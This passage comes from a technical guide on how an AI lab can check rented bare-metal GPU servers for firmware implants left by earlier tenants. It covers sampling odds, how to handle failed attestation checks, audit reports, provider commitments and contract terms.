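With one altered server, this simplifies to *n*/*N*. Testing 32 of 128 servers includes the altered one 32/128 of the time, or 25%.

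With four altered servers, the lab misses all of them only if all four are among the 96 it did not test. The probability that the first is untested is 96/128. Given that, the probability for the next is 95/127, and so on:

(96 × 95 × 94 × 93) / (128 × 127 × 126 × 125) ≈ 31%

The sample therefore includes at least one of the four about 69% of the time. Larger samples help, but slowly if only one server is altered:

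| Servers tested | Includes the only altered server | Includes at least one of four |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 25% | 69% |
| 64 | 50% | 94% |
| 96 | 75% | 99.7% |
| 128 | 100% | 100% |

If one of the 128 servers has been altered, the lab would have to test 122 of them to have a 95% chance of including it, so it might as well test them all.

These figures assume that the test always detects an implant. If it detects one only half the time, independently on each server, a sample of 32 would catch a single altered server 12.5% of the time and at least one of four altered servers about 42% of the time. Running the same test on all 128 servers would raise these chances to 50% and about 94%.

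The last figure is probably too optimistic. An attacker who altered four servers would probably use the same implant on each, and a test that missed it once, for example because it never examines the altered component, would probably miss it every time. In that case, testing every server would find the attack only 50% of the time, however many servers the attacker had altered.

Checking only a sample of servers is riskier for a lab than for a factory that can tolerate a few faulty products, because one altered server with valid cluster credentials may be able to reach the others. Automated checks are also cheap. Even if they kept all 128 servers idle for ten minutes, the lost time would cost about $680 at the assumed price.

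Sampling still makes sense for slow manual work, such as reading months of BMC logs or having the provider copy a flash chip for analysis. The lab should choose the servers to sample at random, after delivery. If the provider chooses them, or knows in advance which ones the lab will test, the formula no longer applies.

### When a check fails

Most mismatches will have harmless causes. The provider may have installed a new firmware version or replaced a network card, or the lab's verifier may lack the right manufacturer certificate. Staff who see many false alarms will be tempted to approve the next one without investigating, so the lab should agree on rules for handling mismatches before the first delivery.

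1. **Hold the server.** Leave it on the holding network and give it no secrets. A day's lost rental is small compared with the possible loss of a model.
2. **Look for a legitimate change.** Ask the provider for its maintenance record and compare the new measurement with the manufacturer's reference value. The provider's explanation alone is not enough, because an attacker could make a change during real maintenance.
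3. **Preserve the evidence.** Save the signed report, nonce, event log, inventory and serial numbers somewhere other than the server. Ask the provider to save the BMC logs and copy the flash before it reflashes anything. Do not restart the server until the investigators have decided whether they need the contents of its memory.
4. **Reject or restore it.** If the firmware is genuine but outdated, the provider can update it and the lab can test the server again. If nobody can explain the mismatch, the lab should reject the server, under whatever rights its contract provides.
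5. **Replace any secret already exposed.** Do this from a machine that has had no contact with the suspect server.

The decision depends on what the lab found:

| Finding | Innocent explanation | What the lab should do |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine but outdated version | The provider has not updated it | Hold, update and repeat all checks |
| An unknown firmware hash | A release missing from the lab's list | Admit it only if the manufacturer confirms the hash |
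| The wrong TPM or GPU identity | A repair, or delivery of a different server | Hold until the provider supplies a record, then repeat all checks |
| An unfamiliar BMC account | A maintenance account | Have the provider identify or remove it, and change all BMC passwords |
| No report from a component | The feature is off or missing | Turn it on, or have the provider reflash the component and record the gap |

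NVIDIA's Infra Controller lets an operator turn a failed report into a new set of approved measurements with a single command. Providers need this after legitimate updates, but it is the easiest way to admit an infected server by mistake. A lab with a similar feature in its own verifier should require a second person to approve each change. Infra Controller can also find the approved set closest to the failed report, which helps staff see whether a mismatch involves firmware code or only a boot setting.

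If the lab finds an unexplained change in the BMC, it should not accept a reflash done through that BMC. It is usually simpler for the provider to supply another server, which must pass the same checks.

One unexplained failure should also make the lab more suspicious of the other servers in the delivery, since an attacker may have rented several. The provider can look up which other machines the same former tenant used. The lab should keep those out of the cluster until it has retested them with the new finding in mind.

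A server that fails a check during the holding stage should have no valuable secrets on it. If the problem appears after admission, the lab may have many secrets to replace, including keys for storage and for joining the cluster, login keys, access tokens for outside services, and any password that staff typed into the console. Replacing them is much easier if each server has its own short-lived credentials, because the lab can cancel one server's access without stopping the rest.

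The lab cannot cancel a stolen copy of its model weights. If the suspect server held them, the lab has to treat them as possibly stolen and check any training results that passed through the machine.

### Repeating the checks

A server that passed last month may now contain different parts. The lab should repeat the full procedure after a repair, a component replacement, a firmware update by the provider or a move to different hardware. It can run the TPM check automatically at every restart.

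A replacement part could contain another tenant's firmware. A provider in a hurry might take a GPU board or network card from a server that a different tenant used the week before. The lab should ask whether each replacement part is new and, if it isn't, whether the provider has reflashed it.

Legitimately replacing a component also makes the server fail its old identity check. In the prototype built by Diamond and colleagues, the owner could issue a "delta" certificate that recorded the change and referred back to the manufacturer's original. For Dell servers, a Dell technician created a new component list and Dell signed it. The provider of a rented server has to arrange the new certificate, and the lab should receive it before readmitting the server so that it can tell whether a new serial number is legitimate.

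A rented instance can move to a different physical server without anyone reporting a repair. When a customer stops one of Oracle's standard bare-metal instances for more than 48 hours, Oracle reclaims the hardware. *Hardware Reclamation for Stopped Bare Metal Instances* says the instance then restarts on a different server. The serial number and the network cards' hardware addresses change, and the UEFI version, UEFI settings and processor microcode may also change.

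The disks, IP addresses and instance details stay the same, so software that identifies machines by IP address could mistake the replacement for the approved server. The lab should tie its approval to the TPM's identity and withhold keys whenever that identity changes. Oracle says customers can keep the same hardware by shutting down the server through the operating system rather than through Oracle's console.

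Oracle lists only general-purpose servers as affected, not GPU servers. An AI lab may still use general-purpose servers to prepare data or manage its cluster, and the servers may hold credentials for the GPU machines.

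## Getting evidence and commitments from the provider

A lab's own checks show a server's condition on the day of delivery. The server's history is in the provider's rental, repair and access records, which the lab can see only if the provider shares them. A provider is most likely to agree to share them before the lab signs the contract, so the lab should decide early which records it needs and how much to trust each kind.

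### Records that only the provider has

A lab cannot tell from the server itself how many customers used it before. The provider will rightly refuse to name them, but it can give the dates of earlier rentals and identify each former customer by a code that stays the same across servers. If one server in a batch failed a check, the codes would show which others its earlier customers had used.

Repairs are easier to document. NVIDIA (2026) has published its requirements for the cloud providers it rents GPUs from. They must supply a repair history for each server, with the ticket dates, the kind of part, the fault and the action taken. They must also let NVIDIA look up the serial numbers of parts such as GPUs, processors and network adapters. The required history does not cover where a replacement part came from, so a lab should ask for that too. NVIDIA accepts disguised serial numbers if each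 part always keeps the same one. These would reveal a swapped part, but a lab could not compare them with the manufacturer's certificate.

The lab also cannot see who has used the management network. NVIDIA requires providers to log every administrative action under the name of the person who took it and to require two people for high-risk actions. Not every provider works this way. Nanos and colleagues found one whose infrastructure key gave administrator access to every host in the cluster without a password. If several employees shared such a key, a log of its use might not show which of them had used it.

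NVIDIA's minimum retention period is 30 days for audit logs and 12 months for evidence about a security incident. If a lab finds an implant three months into a rental, the logs from before delivery could already be gone, because nobody had recognised an incident before they were deleted. Labs should therefore ask the provider to keep the logs for the whole rental and some months afterwards.

Outsiders also can't easily tell whether reclamation ran completely, since a server that missed a step can look like one that didn't. The company that signs the contract may not have any of these records. Nanos and colleagues saw resellers among one provider's customers. A lab renting from a reseller should find out which company controls the BMC and cleans the servers, and get commitments from that company as well.

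### Five grades of evidence

Providers offer several kinds of evidence, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| General security claim | The provider has made a public promise | Which components it covers, and whether anyone keeps it |
| Written procedure | Staff or software are supposed to carry out named steps | Whether they did |
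| Audit report | An outside auditor examined the controls in scope | Anything out of scope, and this particular server |
| Cleaning record for the server | The provider's system logged each step on this machine | Whether a logged success was real |
| Signed measurements that the lab verifies | The measured firmware matched approved values | Unmeasured components and settings, and the server's past |

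This order applies to checking whether the server's firmware is clean today. Signed measurements cannot show whether the provider changed the BMC passwords or reflashed the drives, so a lab should ask for a cleaning record even if it can verify attestation reports itself.

A written procedure is useful only if it mentions firmware. A provider could truthfully say that it follows the default OpenStack process after every rental and still pass an implant to the next tenant, because that process does not reflash any firmware.

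A good cleaning record lists the hash of each firmware image, how and when it was written, the result and any failed attempts. It should also identify the system that confirmed the write. If the BMC reported its own update as successful, the record may be wrong, because malware in the BMC can fake that report, as iLOBleed did.

A lab should ask the provider for signed firmware measurements rather than "attestation", because that word can also refer to company-level security standards. SemiAnalysis' *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works* uses "security attestation" for SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which concern a company's controls, not signed firmware measurements. A provider that has never measured a BMC could therefore truthfully say that it has attestation.

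### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 establish

SOC 2 is an independent auditor's report on a service company's controls. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information-security risks, and a certificate means an outside body found that the company's management system met it.

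Neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 prescribes how to clean a rented server's firmware. The provider chooses its own controls to meet the general requirements, so it can hold both without ever reflashing a BMC. Eclypsium likewise argues that both need adapted controls to cover firmware on bare metal. It sells products for this purpose, but the argument is sound.

NVIDIA accepts a Type 1 report from its providers. This is a weak requirement, because a Type 1 report would not show that anyone had followed the reclamation procedure even once. SemiAnalysis's ClusterMAX criteria are stricter in one respect. According to *The Platform Layer That Upgrades Your ClusterMAX™ Score*, a guide by the software vendor vCluster, they require SOC 2 audits and penetration tests to specifically cover the fast network between GPU servers. A lab could ask for audits and tests that explicitly cover reclamation too.

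The lab should ask for the full SOC 2 report, usually under a confidentiality agreement, and look for four things:

1. Whether the system description includes bare-metal servers and their BMCs.
2. Whether any control requires the provider to reflash firmware between tenants, and for which components.
3. How the auditor tested that control, and any failures the auditor found.
4. Whether the report excludes another company that does part of the work, such as a data-centre operator.

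For ISO 27001, the useful documents are the certificate's scope and the Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls the company has chosen. Even a well-scoped Type 2 report covers the process only in general, since auditors normally test a sample of cases that is unlikely to include the lab's server.

### What four providers have stated

The table compares four companies' own statements. "Ask" means that these statements do not settle the point. The company may still provide the protection or document it elsewhere.

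| Provider | Reflashing between tenants | Tenant access to the BMC | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Ask; its design blocks firmware writes from the host | AWS can block traffic between host and BMC | AWS checks firmware at startup; ask whether tenants can see the result |
| Oracle | Yes, for every new tenancy | Ask | Tenants can download TPM measurements |
| CoreWeave | Ask | BMCs are on isolated networks; ask about access from the host | SPDM at startup; ask whether tenants can get the reports |
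| Lambda | Ask | Lambda keeps control of the BMC | Tenants can use the TPM directly |

Oracle repeats its reflashing promise on the product page for its bare-metal servers, which include models with NVIDIA's B200 and AMD's MI300X. This supports the view that the process covers GPU servers, though the page does not list the components reflashed. Oracle says it reinstalls firmware when it provisions a "new server" or sets up a new customer tenancy (a customer's account in its cloud). It is slightly unclear whether this includes a used server passing between two existing customers. Carne's description implies that it does, but a contract should still require reflashing "every time the server changes customers".

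CoreWeave's *Building for What’s Next* (2025) states that the company's security begins at startup with SPDM firmware attestation. This is better than a general promise because SPDM is a published standard that produces signed results. But the post does not specify which components CoreWeave checks, where its reference values come from, or what happens to a server that fails. The statement could be true even if CoreWeave attested only its DPUs. A lab should ask CoreWeave to relay the lab's own SPDM requests.

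CoreWeave also says in the post that regulated customers can deploy without extra hardening or audit work. That claim is too strong for firmware unless those customers can see the measurements.

CoreWeave's documentation calls its servers "stateless" and says they are validated before deployment. "Stateless" here refers to the configuration each server loads when it starts, not to its firmware. The 2025 post also describes caching customers' data on local NVMe drives, so a lab should not assume that nothing stays in the machine. What persists between tenants matters for most of CoreWeave's business, because SemiAnalysis reports that nearly all its customers use whole machines.

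The table does not include Google, Microsoft, Nebius or Crusoe, but their absence is not evidence against them. A lab considering any of these companies should fill in the same columns from that company's own documents. Eclypsium, a security vendor, says Google uses its Titan security chips as a hardware root of trust, but this summary is not a commitment by Google and does not cover what happens between tenants.

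### What large buyers ask for

According to Nanos and colleagues, frontier labs that rent from GPU clouds insist on "zero-trust" policies, which give no person or machine access merely because it is inside the network. Security chiefs at newer AI labs now help negotiate the contracts. The account does not include contract terms on firmware, so it is only an inference that these labs also demand cleaning records or attestation reports.

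NVIDIA's requirements are the clearest public example of what a large buyer wants. Providers must bring all firmware to a "known good state" between tenants, and all of it must be signed and attested at startup. Providers must also turn off IPMI and keep BMCs on a restricted network that staff can reach only through a hardened gateway. If a provider confirms a compromise of NVIDIA's data or rental, it must tell NVIDIA within 24 hours.

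The firmware requirement still has gaps that a lab should not copy into its own contract. NVIDIA does not define "known good state", so a provider might claim to meet it by comparing version numbers. NVIDIA also does not require the provider to give the customer the attestation results. Where no clear test exists, the provider assesses itself and NVIDIA reviews the assessment, so a provider's statement that it meets NVIDIA's requirements may rest partly on its own judgment.

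Smaller customers can still use the document in negotiations. NVIDIA says it expects providers to offer these services to all customers instead of building them for NVIDIA alone. A provider that has agreed to those terms would find it awkward to tell a smaller lab that they are impossible.

*ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) gives a broader picture of demand but is less specific about firmware. It reviews 77 providers and draws on interviews with more than 200 customers. It presents its criteria, in ten categories from security to pricing, as the features customers expect. None of the criteria in vCluster's guide mentions reflashing between tenants, although the guide may not include SemiAnalysis's full list. SemiAnalysis does ask providers about firmware management in interviews, so a rating may reflect their answers, but a lab cannot see how.

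A high ClusterMAX rating is useful for choosing which providers to approach, but it is weak evidence about a server's firmware. The ratings compare providers with each other and apply to managed clusters, whereas a frontier lab usually rents bare metal and manages it itself. Even a highly rated provider can miss basic updates. Microsoft's Azure had a Gold rating when SemiAnalysis found that Azure's NVIDIA driver was older than the minimum safe version in two test environments. Azure has since moved down to Silver.

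### A request list for the contract

The requests below cover what the lab's own checks miss. The last column shows how much of each request NVIDIA's requirements already include, so the lab can cite them as precedent.

| Request | Terms to ask for | NVIDIA's nearest requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Component coverage | A list of every component with firmware, and whether and how the provider reflashes it | All firmware in a known good state between tenants |
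| Image provenance | The manufacturer, version and hash of each image | Signed firmware |
| Failed reflashes | The server stays out of the pool until someone explains the failure | Validation before a server returns from maintenance |
| Serial-number records | Real serial numbers and TPM identities, recorded before the first rental | Serial numbers or stable substitutes |
| Replacement notice | Notice before a repaired or replacement server rejoins the cluster, with the history of any new part | Repair history, and the reason for each delivery |
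| Fresh attestation | The provider relays the lab's nonce and returns the signed reports | Attestation at startup, with no duty to share it |
| Inspection and rejection | Time to test each server, and the right to refuse one with an unexplained mismatch | None specific to firmware |
| Incident notice | Notice within 24 hours, including about servers the lab used in the past | 24 hours for serious or confirmed cases, 72 hours for others |
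| Cleaning on return | Erase the drives and memory, reflash the firmware, replace the BMC passwords and send the lab the record | Drive and memory erasure, and a reset of the TPM and BIOS |

The lab needs prompt notice of replacement servers because some providers bring them into service automatically. CoreWeave says its software can detect a fault in a rack, quarantine the affected server and put healthy ones into service within minutes. This helps training runs, but a new server could receive the cluster's keys before the lab has checked it. The contract should require every replacement to start on the lab's holding network.

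The incident clause needs to cover servers the lab has already returned. A provider might discover an implant months after the lab's rental ends. If the clause covered only current servers, the provider would not have to tell the lab, which might then leave stolen credentials in use.

The contract should also say who pays for the servers while the lab tests them. At the $4 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, holding 128 servers for one day costs $98,304. If the lab has to pay this, its staff will be under pressure to approve a doubtful server. A fair compromise would be to start billing when a server passes, with a time limit on testing so that the lab cannot delay without a reason.

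A small lab may not get everything on the list. In September 2026 Nanos, Harshe and Kruse described the supply of available GPUs as having "gone to zero", which leaves customers with little bargaining power. If a provider will agree to only a few requests, the lab should probably prioritize component coverage, rejection rights and incident notice, which require little new engineering from the provider. Relaying attestation requests takes more work, but a provider that already collects SPDM reports has done much of it.

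### New, reserved and shared hardware

A lab can avoid much of the risk from former tenants by renting servers that nobody has rented before. It can also reserve particular servers for its exclusive use. NVIDIA defines reserved capacity as committed to one tenant and unavailable to any other, but a contract may use "reserved" more loosely, so the lab should check that the provider cannot lend the lab's servers to others when they are idle.

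| Hardware | Risk it avoids | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Previously unused servers | Former tenants | What happened in the factory, in transit and during the provider's own testing |
| Used servers reserved for the lab | Other tenants during the reservation | Who used the servers earlier, and how well the provider cleaned them |
| Servers from a shared pool | None | The same, for a history that grows with every rental |

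"New" also needs a definition. NVIDIA asks for the date each server entered production, but a server may have had users before then. Providers lend clusters to outside testers such as SemiAnalysis, sometimes before they have finished commissioning them. Such a server might count as never rented even though outsiders had administrator rights on it. The lab should ask for a statement that nobody outside the provider has had administrator access to the server.

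A reservation covers a server, but replacement parts may come from shared stock. A used part could therefore reintroduce the risk that the reservation was meant to avoid.

How much a shared server's history matters depends on the quality of the cleaning. Suppose each of *n* former tenants had a small probability *q* of leaving an implant, and each reclamation independently removes an implant with probability *r*. The most recent tenant's implant has been through one reclamation, the previous tenant's through two, and so on. The probability that the next customer receives an implant is then roughly:

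*q* × [(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + … + (1 − *r*)^*n*]

With twelve former tenants and an assumed *q* of 1 in 10,000, a provider that never cleans firmware would pass on an implant about 12 times in 10,000. If each reclamation removes 90% of implants, the risk falls to about 1 in 90,000, and nearly all of it comes from the most recent tenant rather than earlier ones.

However, the assumption of independence may be wrong. An implant that survives one reclamation because the provider never reflashes that component will survive the others too. If one implant in ten can survive every reclamation, the risk is 1.2 in 10,000, about eleven times higher, and it grows with each new tenant. A lab should therefore be more willing to pay extra for new or reserved servers when the provider's component list has gaps.

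The disadvantage of a reserved server is that it might run for a year or more without reclamation, which a shared server may go through every month. If an intruder in the lab's own systems leaves an implant on a reserved server, it could stay there all that time. A lab with a long reservation should ask the provider to reflash each server on a schedule, perhaps every few months or whenever a repair takes it out of the cluster anyway.
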